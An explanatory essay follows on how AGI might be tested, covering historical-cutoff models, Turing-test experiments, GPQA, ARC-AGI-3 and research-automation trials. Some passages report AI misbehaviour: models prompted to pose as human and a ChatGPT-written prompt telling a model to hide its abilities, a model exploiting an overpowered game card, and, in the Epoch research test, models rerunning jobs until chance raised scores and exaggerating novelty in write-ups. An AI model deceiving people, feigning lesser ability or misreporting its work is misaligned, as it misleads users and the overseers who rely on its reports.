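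Mentat's *The Einstein test* gives a different version, with a cut-off before 1905 and special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, as the target. The February proposal named 1911 and general relativity. A machine with texts up to 1911 could read about special relativity and Einstein's idea that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration, but it would have to turn these into a theory in which matter curves space and time. A machine with only pre-1905 texts would have to find special relativity in puzzling experiments and half-right equations.

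Neither test works on an ordinary language model. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha notes that every current model already contains knowledge of the great discoveries. Telling a model to act as if it lacked this knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Running either test therefore requires training a new model on old texts.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, spent about a month doing this with roughly 22 billion words from before 1900. The model was small. Hugging Face's page for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese report that draws on an article in *Nature*, writes that Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift and experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in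 which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 reports that the model once explained the photoelectric effect by suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but that it failed most of the time. Mentat adds that the model explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers, and quotes Hla's verdict of "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition".

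The near misses are weak evidence of discovery. Readers notice them because they already know about photons, whereas physicists in 1900 would have had to pick them out without that knowledge. The lift was also a generous hint. But the failures are weak evidence too, because we can learn hardly anything about what a large model could do from one this small, trained on so little text. Hla built a second model of the same size, described in Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers the electron theory of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz but not special relativity.

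Larger historical models need more text, and later material tends to get in. Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *Introducing talkie* repeats Hassabis's question as a reason for building such models. His test won't work on Talkie, because books from the 1920s explain relativity. Its makers could instead check whether it can come up with later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 or the mathematics in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. But 张 reports that the computer scientist Nick Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some historical documents carry the wrong date, and scanning introduces other errors. Modern software for reading scanned pages may also insert present-day facts into old text, so Talkie's makers used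 older software.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks. The researchers gave their model short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, each with its year, and calculated how surprising each description was to the model. Later events should be more surprising to a model with no information from after 1913, and the scores did start to rise around the cut-off. This is a sensible check on the whole collection of texts, but a test of relativity needs a stricter one, because a single misdated page from a physics textbook could reveal the answer and barely change the average.

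No model had passed by late 2026, and Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models can't. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction is inferring a general rule from many cases, deduction is working out what follows from given premises, and abduction is guessing a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and couldn't have deduced its axioms because they were the premises he started from. A language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of the leap to those assumptions.

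That is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case. An experiment that 张 describes supports part of it. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, to see whether it would find the law. Despite having plenty of data, the model missed this simple rule and came up with a different, wrong law for each system. But it was a specialised system for predicting orbits, so its failure doesn't show that no language model could succeed.

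Only one physicist alive in 1915 found general relativity, with help from a few mathematicians. Hassabis still has a reason for setting the bar there, since he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including Einstein's. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he also mentions Picasso and Mozart. No person has all these abilities, so he is comparing the machine with humanity's best rather than with any individual. If he treats rediscovering relativity only as proof of AGI, a machine that fails can still be as intelligent as nearly everyone.

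### What the proofs of 2026 show

AI can do more than repeat known results, at least in mathematics, where it has already discovered things that no person knew. In May 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture. In October, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) described OpenAI's internal experiments proving hard problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AI can't have copied these results from its training data, because nobody had written them down.

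The proofs also seem to involve more than deduction. According to 张, Mullainathan regards the Erdős result as a real conceptual advance because the AI didn't search by brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. The AI still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Long proofs often need new concepts, so a machine that can prove difficult theorems must be able to do some of what Zahavy calls jumping, even if the jumps are small.

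But people had chosen these problems, stated them precisely and made them famous. Hassabis says in the heise online article that a machine should produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not only solve an equation or a conjecture. Deutsch would ask why the machine decided to work on Erdős's conjecture, and the answer may be that someone told it to.

Success in mathematics may also not carry over to physics. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to the common assumption that AI will solve quantum gravity next. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof line by line, but a physical theory can be free of logical errors and still be wrong about the world, and testing it may take an experiment that nobody can yet perform. This slows human physicists as much as a machine physicist, so it isn't evidence that the machine is less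 intelligent.

These proofs are a problem for anyone who treats discovery as the mark of general intelligence. Machines have now settled a question that had been open for 80 years, which very few mathematicians ever do, yet many critics still deny that the machines have human-level intelligence. The critics may be right, but their reason must then be that the machines lack breadth or don't choose their own problems, and either reason implies that discovery alone is not enough.

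### Doing a job

Andrew Ng objects that neither fooling a judge nor answering a fixed set of questions measures whether a machine can do useful work, which is what companies want. He proposed the "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* in January 2026. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate to do on it. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback throughout. Ng compares this to what a company might expect of a remote worker without a webcam. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

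Ng values the judge's freedom in Turing's test and keeps it. The judge can design any experience, and neither the machine nor the human hears about it in advance. Developers have nothing specific to prepare for, as with open-ended questions. Ng drops the requirement to imitate a human because of the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, where fake typing errors may have done more than intelligence to fool the judges.

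The extra days also matter because a two-hour interview can't show whether a candidate remembers on Thursday what the trainer said on Monday. Hassabis says that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because what it looks up during a session doesn't change the model and is gone afterwards. A machine could get round this by keeping good notes, as many employees do, and would rightly get credit for that in Ng's test.

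The pass mark is less clear, because Ng describes one piece of work and doesn't specify how many a machine must complete. Suppose a machine can match skilled people in 70 per cent of the jobs a judge might pick. It would pass a single test 70 per cent of the time, but it would pass ten in a row less than 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Repeating the test also has the same problem as requiring a machine to do most human professions, because by the tenth job it has probably competed with ten different people.

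Defenders of the interview can reply that a lot of work consists of talking, such as taking calls or teaching field theory to graduate students. Interviews are also much cheaper than several days of supervised work for every candidate. Employers use them for the same reason, though many add a trial period because some people interview far better than they work.

Ng's test also covers only work that someone can do through a computer. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reader asked whether a conversation already covered real-world problems, since people can talk about them. Another participant answered that describing an action as well as a human does is different from performing it as well, and that for physical movement, describing is much easier. Ng's judge could expose a machine that explains bookkeeping perfectly and then gets the accounts wrong, but not one that explains how to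 turn a patient in bed without being able to do it.

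## Which humans set the standard, and what judges reward

People who think the technical test is too hard want ordinary people to set the pass mark, while those who think it is fair or too easy usually have experts in mind. Contests and experiments with live judges show that a player can lose by knowing too much when ordinary people are the standard, but they can't settle which side is right.

### Too much Shakespeare

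The first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston in 1991, limited each conversation to one topic. Cynthia Clay, one of the human players, answered questions on Shakespeare, and three judges decided she was a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Cowen and Dawson mention this case in their essay on intelligent people who would fail such a test.

The judge's reasoning made some sense, because a computer can store all of Shakespeare's plays, while most people can quote only a few lines. But a judge grading the answers would have given Clay high marks for the knowledge that made her look like a machine.

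Judges fairly often mistake a person for a machine, an error that Warwick and Shah (2015) call the confederate effect in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which judges assessed one hidden player at a time and recognised real people as human only 66 per cent of the time.

The chatbot Eugene Goostman benefited from low expectations. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a test at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, and about a third of the judges failed to identify it as a machine. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 per cent, a figure from Turing's prediction for the year 2000, and announced that Goostman had passed.

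Warwick and Shah print one of the successful conversations. The judge, an expert on robots, asked both hidden players the same simple questions. The human gave brief answers and didn't know his body mass index. Goostman gave its height but wouldn't reveal its weight, saying its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information. When the judge asked about its qualifications, it answered, "I'm not gonna tell you." The judge decided both players were human, despite knowing that one had to be a machine.

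An adult who dodged those questions would seem evasive, but a 13-year-old might just seem cheeky. Few people expect a boy of that age to know much or to write perfect English as a foreign language. The persona therefore led judges to compare the machine with children, although the other hidden player was a grown man. By the same method, a machine could claim to be two years old and pass by typing random letters.

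Warwick and Shah think passing the Turing test shows only that a machine can keep up its own version of human conversation for a few minutes. They don't claim that Goostman was intelligent. Its persona would have been useless in a graded exam, because examiners give no marks for charm when a question goes unanswered.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first results of a stricter test in 2025. In each game, a judge chatted by text with one person and one machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had at most five minutes before saying which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine in half the games, so the bar was 50 per cent instead of the 30 per cent used for Goostman. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a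 longer test.

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the hidden human, and nobody learned whether their verdicts were right. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and the machine's replies were delayed according to their length. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

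Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. All the language models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave them background, such as recent news. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with a longer prompt, which told the models to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

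| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge of physics. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, which has no knowledge of physics. These results would make no sense if the test mainly measured intelligence or knowledge.

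Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so a judge who always chose the opposite of their first instinct would have been right that often. Strictly speaking, then, judges could distinguish GPT-4.5 from people, although they usually misidentified which was which. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another in the same test. They suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like a slangy 19-year-old.

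Some philosophers have since cited the 73 per cent in arguing that AGI already exists. Jones and Bergen conclude more modestly that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only about 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning, a figure given as a share of games in the paper's results but as a share of participants in its discussion. A machine could therefore win most games without judges testing its knowledge. The 300-character limit was also too short for a graduate-level account of field theory.

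Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they treated a player's lack of knowledge as a sign of being human. One judge correctly picked the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* criticises Turing's sample request for a sonnet because most people couldn't write one on short notice. If both players decline, the judge learns nothing. A question about quantum field theory has the same fault when the human player is an ordinary adult, unless the machine reveals itself by answering well.

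The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and mathematics questions but also did better with nearly every other kind, so their choice of questions probably isn't the main reason. Jones and Bergen suggest that sharing a campus with the human players helped. A student can ask where to get lunch, and a fellow student will know. Such local knowledge makes a player seem more human because the judge expects it, whereas Clay's judges didn't expect anyone to know Shakespeare so well.

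### Answers of equal quality

A Hamburg study, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), separates the quality of an answer from how human it seems. The researchers collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Graders marked 295 of 400 human answers (74 per cent) and 119 of GPT-4's 120 (99 per cent) as fully correct. The researchers then kept only the correct answers and paired each of GPT-4's with a human one. They did the same with GPT-5, using new human answers.

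Each of 3,824 people judged one pair of answers, without any live conversation. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's. Zhao and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 means guessing and higher scores mean they were better at telling the two apart.

| Judges and answers | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
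| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 beat ordinary people in the graded test but failed the imitation test on the same stories, because people could pick out its answers. Nobody had told it to imitate a person, but the results still show that a model can outperform people in one test and fail the other, even when the questions need no specialist knowledge.

The differences were in the writing. A simple statistical model could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, none of which shows whether the writer understood the story. People mostly relied on length, which worked for GPT-4, whose answers were longer, but not for GPT-5, whose answers were not. GPT-5's answers could still be recognised by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but most people paid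 little attention to either.

### A Finnish test and a group chat

Bergen thought that the models could seem human but might not be able to work out how on their own, because they needed a researcher's persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested this in Finland in May 2026 by describing their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it to write the prompt. ChatGPT mostly wrote instructions for hiding what the model can do. It told the model to play an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 and "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and recommended forgetting details, avoiding textbook structure and not understanding everything too quickly.

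Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as a judge and as another judge's hidden human. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be from about a third to two-thirds, so the result doesn't show that they were only guessing.

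Colloquial Finnish misled the judges. They took it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, but they were right in only two of those and wrong in 15. In earlier research without machines, judges had spotted impostors most reliably by their language. Segersven and Henttonen had expected majority Finns to be hard to imitate, because even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, struggled to do it in an earlier study.

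Machines did worse in the "Turing Hotel", a group chat described by Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*. Seventeen people and 19 AI agents met in rooms of four for three minutes, and then each had to say who was human. The people's accuracy was 72 per cent and the AI agents' 47 per cent. These figures are hard to compare with chance, because the paper describes a strict rule, under which a judge had to identify every human in the room and nobody else, but also reports other scores that don't fit that rule.

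The agents ran on fairly small, freely available models, which were much weaker than the best systems of 2026. People's messages averaged 5.3 words, while the agents wrote messages more than three times as long and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Knowledge probably mattered very little in such short chats.

### Longer conversations

Warwick and Shah kept their tests to five minutes because they thought the programs weren't ready for longer ones. In 2015 they considered a 20-minute test extremely difficult for a machine. Jones and Bergen have since run 15-minute tests, with 396 games and 205 new Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In five-minute games against Prolific workers, they had picked LLaMa 65 per cent of the time. The extra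 time may have helped the judges a little, but the drop could also be chance.

Other studies don't find a clear effect of length either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people were no better at recognising long AI-written group discussions than short ones. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports the same for spoken conversations, though the machines did badly at any length. Judges took the best speech system for a human in 38 per cent of its English responses, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. The speech results are relevant to Barnett's adversarial test on Metaculus, which allows audio files.

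Barnett's test lasts two hours, and these results provide little evidence about hard questioning of that length. The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each and spent part of the time answering someone else's questions. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, conversations had a median of 22 messages. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future research.

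### Better judges

Judges who know more about AI haven't consistently done better. Goostman fooled a robotics expert. Warwick and Shah describe an Oxford philosophy professor who took part in nine tests with students in 2008. The professor reported that the machines had been easy to spot, but the group had identified both hidden players correctly in only five of the nine. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy. In the Hamburg study, frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human ones.

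Knowledge of the community the machine claims to belong to may be more useful. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers notice such gaps because they have been frightened on a rock face themselves.

The best judges so far are machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various AI systems on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these games, compared with 78 per cent for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 89 per cent for GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Human accuracy was 69 per cent against machines without the persona and 40 per cent against those with it. Claude's accuracy also fell, from 96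 to 59 per cent, while GPTZero's hardly changed.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa seemed human to the people they talked to, but GPTZero could detect them. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and it was right only 59 per cent of the time against ELIZA, which Claude identified every time. Its success against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa shows that they write in a recognisable way, not that they are less intelligent than people. Hager and colleagues add that the newer judges may have been trained on text from the older models.

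Some machines are poor judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

A physicist acting as judge could also check the answers to physics questions, but a correct answer would still count against a machine whose human rival was an ordinary adult. None of these experiments recruited human players for their academic knowledge, so nobody knows how the models would have done against a physicist.

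### Fair comparison groups

Judges in imitation tests with ordinary players penalise a machine for showing broad technical knowledge, but knowledge it doesn't show makes little difference. The size of this penalty is unclear because the persona prompts changed the machine's tone, spelling and slang as well as how much it seemed to know. An experimenter could measure the penalty by giving a model two personas that differ only in education, such as a history student and a physics student, and having judges ask both about physics. The persona whose education matches the human player's should win more often.

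In an imitation test, the human players should be the kind of people the machine claims to be, and the judges should know such people well. A machine that plays a 13-year-old boy should compete with 13-year-old boys, and a pass should count only as evidence that it converses like a boy of that age. If its makers want to claim that a machine converses like an ordinary adult, they should compare it with ordinary adults. The machine would then have to hide any knowledge of physics that an ordinary adult wouldn't have.

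A test with questions about quantum field theory needs physicists as the human players. But no kind of specialist would work if the questions covered several advanced fields, because the judge would recognise them by the gaps in their knowledge. Feigenbaum avoided this problem by testing one field at a time.

The people in a graded technical test only have to represent the standard the machine is supposed to meet. To show that a machine matches specialists, its developers should compare it with a specialist in each field separately. Anthony's three graduate students represent a different standard, one highly educated person who has to answer questions from several fields.

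Ordinary adults are a poor comparison group for a graduate-level exam, because a machine could beat nearly all of them with only a few marks. They are a much better comparison group for the Hamburg stories, where people got 74 per cent of the answers fully right, which leaves room for a machine to do clearly better or clearly worse.

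## Whether technical knowledge comes before or after ordinary competence

People learn to pack a suitcase long before they learn field theory, and most never learn field theory. People who think a technical test sets the bar too high tend to assume that machines will learn in the same order. If they did, machines would match ordinary adults long before they could pass a physics interview, and the test would wrongly reject them during that period. If machines reach graduate physics first, the test would instead pass machines that can't do what any adult can.

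Feigenbaum proposed taking a machine through an undergraduate degree, a master's and a PhD, in the order people follow. Others had reason to doubt that machines would develop in the same order as people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. The specialists in the AGI-09 survey disagreed about whether a third-grader's abilities would come before a Nobel laureate's.

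### Eighth-grade science in 2016

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A month earlier, the best program in a worldwide contest had scored 59 per cent on science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds.

*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the four-month contest run by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Of the 780 teams that entered, 170 submitted a final program. Every question had four possible answers. The organisers gave teams 2,500 questions for training and hid the 2,583 real test questions among almost 19,000 fake ones to prevent cheating by answering them by hand.

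Guessing would score 25 per cent, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 per cent. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31 per cent, and the next two teams were about a point behind. Linhart's program mostly searched textbooks, Wikipedia and quiz websites for text that matched the question, which Linhart estimated could score 55 per cent on its own. The last few points came from non-scientific clues in the way people write exams, such as the length of each answer.

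Some questions needed only a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell, while others needed experience of the world. One was about how a star's distance from Earth relates to its other characteristics. The right answer was that a nearer star looks brighter. In two of the wrong answers, the star itself grew or shrank. All three winning programs got the question wrong, though anyone who has walked towards a street lamp could work it out.

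So even within a school exam, the programs acquired facts before everyday understanding. But they were so far below graduate level that it still seemed plausible they would follow the human order and gain everyday understanding before graduate-level knowledge. Schoenick and colleagues wrote that no existing system could get beyond the surface of the text to its meaning, and all three winners thought a score of 80 per cent or more would require deeper reasoning.

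### Graduate-level questions

GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 barely beat guessing, came out in 2023. Specialists in biology, chemistry and physics wrote multiple-choice questions that other specialists in the same field could answer but outsiders couldn't, even with a search engine. According to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks AI test results, specialists scored about 65 per cent in their own field, and experts from other fields scored 34 per cent.

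Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.0 per cent, missing about eight questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3 per cent, or about one more mistake. By then the test could hardly separate the leading models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index because models had "saturated" it.

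Both GPQA and the Allen contest offered four answers to each question, so we can correct for guessing in the same way. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives these estimates:

| Candidate | Score | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search, Allen contest | 40.7% | 21% |
| Winning program, Allen contest | 59.3% | 46% |
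| Expert from another field, GPQA | 34% | 12% |
| Specialist in the field, GPQA | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 95% |

The formula is crude because a candidate can often rule out one or two answers. The human scores also seem to come from a larger set of questions than the 198 in GPQA Diamond, so the comparison between people and GPT-6 Astra is rough, but the gap between 65 and 96 per cent is still large.

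The outsiders' score of 34 per cent supports the view that a broad technical test is too hard. They were experts in another subject and had access to the web, but they knew perhaps one answer in eight. A specialist who sat an exam with equal parts biology, chemistry and physics would average about 44 per cent, close to the students' 46.7 per cent in the invented example about Anthony's exam. A machine that scored 96 per cent would beat the specialist and the students, and its lead would not depend on how the marks are added up.

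Humanity's Last Exam is harder and much broader. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes it as 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, intended as the last closed-ended academic exam that AI would need. Its makers collected questions from specialists around the world and threw out those that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, whatever the models knew. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent. No individual has studied all the subjects, so both scores are almost certainly beyond any one person.

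### Ten abilities

The exams show how early models acquired technical knowledge, but not which abilities they acquired later. For that we need the same models' results on tasks most adults can do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, provides some for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each ability counts for ten points. The list leaves out physical skills and covers only what well-educated people can often do, so a machine gets no extra credit for knowing more than they do.

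| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
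| Retrieving memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Storing memories | Recall a shopping list from earlier | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for remembering anything new, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. It also got no marks for working out an unstated card-sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", or for visual reasoning. One visual reasoning task is to choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, which most adults who could not solve a calculus problem could do.

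But the scores don't simply reverse the human order. Both models got full marks for common sense, on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 did so while scoring zero for geometry and calculus. This kind of common sense therefore came before calculus, while the ability in the zip example was still missing in 2025. Two models are too few to establish a law, but the pattern fits what they learned from.

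 People have written a great deal about sandwiches and calculus, and very little about how a zip goes round a suitcase.

Psychologists derived the ten abilities by grouping tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do fairly well on the others. GPT-5's scores, which range from zero to ten, don't follow that tendency, so a high score on one ability doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

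The memory score of zero is probably out of date for systems that can keep records. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra take notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work for details missing from the notes. Such a system could look up the shopping list, as a forgetful person would.

### Puzzles that need no education

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.0 per cent on the second.

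The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Unlike a physics exam, none of this requires schooling.

An ordinary adult who tried a random ARC-AGI-3 game would be more likely to fail than succeed. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two people beat each one. On the 25 games with published results, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

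The models' scores rose very quickly:

- In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.
- GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent.
- By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own software.

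These scores depend on how few moves a player uses as well as on whether the player finishes. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, the model needed fewer moves on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who completed the level. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and was proved wrong within months.

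The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Most of the remaining gap on these games therefore seems to have been due to limited memory, the same weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

The best models had overtaken specialists on GPQA by about the end of 2024, nearly two years before a model did this well on ARC-AGI-3. But the ARC Prize Foundation designs each new version around what machines still can't do, just as Humanity's Last Exam kept the questions that models got wrong. Anyone who replaces a test whenever machines pass it will always have a test that machines fail, so the dates at which models acquired each ability are better evidence of which came first.

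### Getting better with practice

Most people get better at a board game by playing it repeatedly. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that models showed little sign of improving over 30 plays of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game. Epoch AI puts their scores far below those of expert players. In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned.

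In a later and more impressive result, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improved substantially over ten games, nearly as much as people do. They were the first models to do this. So models could answer graduate physics questions at least a year before they could learn from practice at a board game, as children can.

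### Office work and research

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, if AGI means being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds that the model falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but says these gaps are no longer simple errors. That makes them harder to find in a short interview. A question about a watermelon and a sandwich bag, which would have exposed many earlier systems, would probably reveal nothing about this one.

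Longer tasks still reveal weaknesses in AI models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Artificial Analysis replaced GPQA Diamond with tests of office work, including one in which models answer questions about 100 long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra came first with only 33.2 per cent. But an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and there are nearly 13 per document. If each document has one task and the criteria are independent, a model that meets 92 per cent of them would get about a third of the tasks fully right (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). We would need people's scores under the same rule to tell whether the model is worse than a careful clerk.

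Research is harder to place, because few people can do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a new way of training AI. Epoch chose a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on the technique, 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and told them to beat a strong existing method. The models had no internet access.

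On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and allowing for that reduces the figure to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new the work was.

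Two newer models had probably been trained on text about the technique, but they still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. The evidence comes from one task and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

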